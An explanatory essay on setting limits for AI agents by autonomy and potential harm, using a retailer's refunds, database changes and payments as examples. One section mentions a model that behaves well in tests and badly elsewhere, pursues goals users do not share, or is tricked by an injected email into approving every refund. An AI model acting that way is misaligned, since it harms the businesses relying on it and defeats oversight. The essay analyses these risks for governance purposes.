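### Tasks whose harm nobody knows in advance

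A request such as "Sort out our supplier accounts" could lead an AI agent to read a few invoices or to change bank details and pay everyone, so nobody can assign the request a worst credible harm before seeing what the agent does. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, adds that some harms from agents, such as misinformation, may become visible only over time or at large scale.

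The retailer can grade the agent's permissions instead of the request. If the agent's account cannot make payments, the worst credible harm does not include a wrong payment. Hsu and colleagues have banks list the permitted and prohibited actions, and Reavis wants software to enforce the limits because a written policy does not stop an agent that has access. An agent that needs to take a more dangerous action has to stop and ask.

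This works less well when the harm comes through information. An agent that is only allowed to write reports can still persuade the retailer to drop a sound supplier. The retailer can keep a person responsible for the decision, but it cannot limit the loss the way a payment cap would.

### Levels for systems and harm for uses

An autonomy level usually describes an agent, but the harm the agent could do depends on where someone uses it. The same agent might manage test data in one company and patients' records in another, so a certificate for the product would be of little help in judging the risk in either company.

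The permission should therefore cover one agent, in one setting, for one kind of action. Hsu and colleagues attach their tiers to the deployment, including the model version, tools and access rights. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents involving deployed systems, supports this. What users could see, stop or undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the model. All 12 kinds of failure in the study occurred at both of the autonomy levels it compared. The certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* already depend partly on the agent's environment.

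This approach requires a large number of permissions. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose a permission for the shared platform that limits how much autonomy any agent on it can have and how dangerous its actions can be. Individual agents inherit these limits, so they need less separate evidence. But a breach of the platform's limits invalidates the permissions of every agent that relies on them.

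### Harmless steps that add up

An agent might change a supplier's bank details, which looks like a routine database change. The next day, the payment system sends $5 million to the new account. Steps that are each within their own limits can exceed a limit when combined. This can also happen when the steps are split among several agents, with one finding the data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it.

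Engineers can grade each step by the worst outcome it can lead to. The change of bank details then goes in the payment row of the grid, even though it moves no money. Hsu and colleagues similarly want banks to record the combined action and test the agents together.

Limits on single actions should be combined with a limit on the total. With a cap of $1,000 per payment, an agent could still lose $5 million in 5,000 payments. A daily cap of $20,000 would stop it after 20 such payments in a day. These measures cover only combinations of actions that somebody has thought of or that a total can limit. Leveson found the same difficulty in older kinds of engineering.

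### Misconduct and attack

A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks does not account for attackers who choose the inputs, or for a model that pursues aims its users do not share. Rabanser and colleagues measure neither, and warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while its goals conflict with what the user wants. More test runs would not reveal a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

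The threshold is therefore only one condition for autonomy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also requires a person to decide, however good the agent's record is, if outsiders can influence what the agent reads and nobody can independently check its conclusions. It keeps the power to stop the agent outside the AI models, since an attacker who controls a model may control every check that relies on it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that use one model in several layers of protection.

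To calculate its loss from an attack, the retailer can assume that every action fails. Suppose a customer's email tricks the agent into approving every refund. If refunds are capped at $100 each and the agent receives 1,000 requests a day, the retailer could lose up to $100,000 a day. Limiting total refunds to $5,000 a day would cap the loss at that amount, whatever the agent's failure rate.

### Understated severity

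If limits are stricter for greater harm, a developer has a reason to understate the harm. Moving an agent's task from the $50,000 row to the $50 row makes the limit 1,000 times looser, far more than most developers could gain by improving the model. Boeing's classification of MCAS shows that a company can also underestimate severity by making optimistic assumptions about how people will respond.

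In *Recursive Governance*, the business unit assigns the impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The countersignature helps guard against a careless manager, but the officer works for the same company. An outside assessor would be more independent, as in the highest of the three assurance levels that Hsu and colleagues propose. Another safeguard would be to start each task in the worst class that the agent's permissions allow and require the developer to provide evidence to move it down.

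Liability gives developers a financial reason to be honest about the harm their systems could cause. Interface proposes shifting responsibility from users towards developers as autonomy rises, as British law does for self-driving cars. A developer that understated the harm would then pay a larger share of the compensation. But liability works poorly for harms that victims cannot easily notice, prove or trace to one company, and Interface expects agents to cause many of these.

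### The cost of refusing autonomy

Strict limits on agents can also do harm, because the people who do the work instead make mistakes and take time. Suppose a retailer's clerks send one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account, and an agent would do so once in 100,000. The agent doesn't meet the grid's limit of 1 in 800,000, so the retailer keeps the clerks and makes five times as many wrong payments as the agent would. The FAA avoided this mistake with small aeroplanes when it accepted cheaper equipment that prevents more accidents than it causes.

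A company should therefore compare the agent with the current way of doing the job before refusing it permission. The company still needs evidence that the agent is better. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 payments without a failure, and an agent whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 would probably fail at least once in that many.

Delay belongs in the calculation too. If waiting for a reviewer costs D, the condition for dropping review becomes

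p < (C + D) ÷ (rL)

In a hypothetical example, an agent blocks bank cards when it suspects fraud. A wrong block costs $50, and a review costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes. Thieves take an average of $20 while the bank waits for the review. Including that loss raises the highest error rate at which the agent should act without review from 12.5% to 62.5%. Hsu and colleagues give card-fraud decisions as an example of their highest autonomy tier because the system has to decide within milliseconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* accepts unattended action against fast cyberattacks for the same reason, as long as a person has set the boundaries beforehand and the organisation can quickly reverse the system's actions.

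### Three designs for the rule

A regulator or company could set one success rate for each autonomy level, use a grid of autonomy and harm, or require more careful work as the stakes rise without setting a failure rate. For the retailer's agent, with its dangerous failure rate of 1 in 5,000, the results might be:

| Design | Refunds | Database changes | $5 million payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% success for unattended work | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended |
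| Grid of autonomy and harm | Unattended | A person watches | Not permitted |
| More careful work for higher stakes | Unattended after basic tests | Unattended with a tested backup | A person checks each payment independently |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to understand and enforce, but it works only when the tasks could cause similar harm. It could suit an agent that only issues small refunds. It works badly across all three jobs because, at 99%, the average loss is 50 cents per refund and $50,000 per payment. A threshold strict enough for the payments would require 2.4 million tests without a failure before the agent could issue a $50 refund.

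The grid avoids this, but someone has to name a tolerable loss, grade the harm honestly and measure dangerous failures separately for each kind of task. Companies have often avoided naming a tolerable loss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance because the framework referred to "severe harm" without defining it. The grid also requires enough testing. Supporting the unattended limit of 1 in 8,000 for database changes would take about 24,000 changes without a dangerous failure. That is feasible in a good simulation, but most companies could not gather the evidence needed for the payment row.

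The third design can cover cases that testing cannot reach. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose an "assurance contract" for agents that run computer networks. For each autonomy level, the contract specifies permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and spending limits, and requires that changes can be undone. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), these requirements depend on a score for possible consequences. An agent may scale a service or roll back a change by itself if it supplies the required evidence, but several people must sign before it can change network security rules.

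This design needs evidence that the extra work reduces failures, but there is a gap in that evidence, as there is for aircraft software. Bilal and colleagues found fairly good evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings or run without a person, where a company would depend on it most.

A company can combine the grid with graded requirements. The retailer could use measured limits for refunds and database changes. For payments, it could require a second person to look up the bank details without seeing the agent's answer, and set a cap that the agent cannot change.
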